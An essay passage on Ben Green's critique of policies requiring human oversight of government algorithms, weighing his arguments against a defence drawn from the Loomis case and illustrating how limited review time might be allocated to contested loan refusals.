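In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher who had tested how people use risk scores, reviews 41 such policies and argues that they assume abilities people lack. The policies expect officials to notice when an algorithm is wrong and to overrule it in the right cases, but people in experiments with machine advice often fail to do this, and training has not reliably solved the problem.

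Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm. They make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, because the agency can promise that a person will catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, that person may get the blame instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that sold it.

The evidence supports Green's first argument as a general warning, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails, because some judges and doctors overrule machines well. His remedy allows for cases where oversight works. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and would then put the proposal to democratic review. The agency would bear the burden of proof before it used the system, rather than a defendant or borrower bearing it afterwards.

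A defender of human oversight could reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. A named decision maker can give reasons, hear objections and take responsibility, even if they are no more accurate than the machine. In *Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record how relevant and reliable a risk score was. She argued that this would give appeals courts something to review and the public an explanation it could understand.

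This reply is convincing only if the named person had a real chance to decide otherwise. Someone with 72 seconds per case can sign a decision, but the reasons they give will mostly repeat the machine's output. Holding them responsible would be unfair and would not improve the next decision.

Providing reasons and appeals also doesn't require a person to review every case beforehand. Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 loans and the bank has 25 hours for human review. Its staff could spend 90 seconds on every refusal, or half an hour on each of the 50 that applicants contest. With the second arrangement, a reviewer has time to study those 50 cases and can change the results, but an applicant who was wrongly refused and didn't know they could object gets no review.
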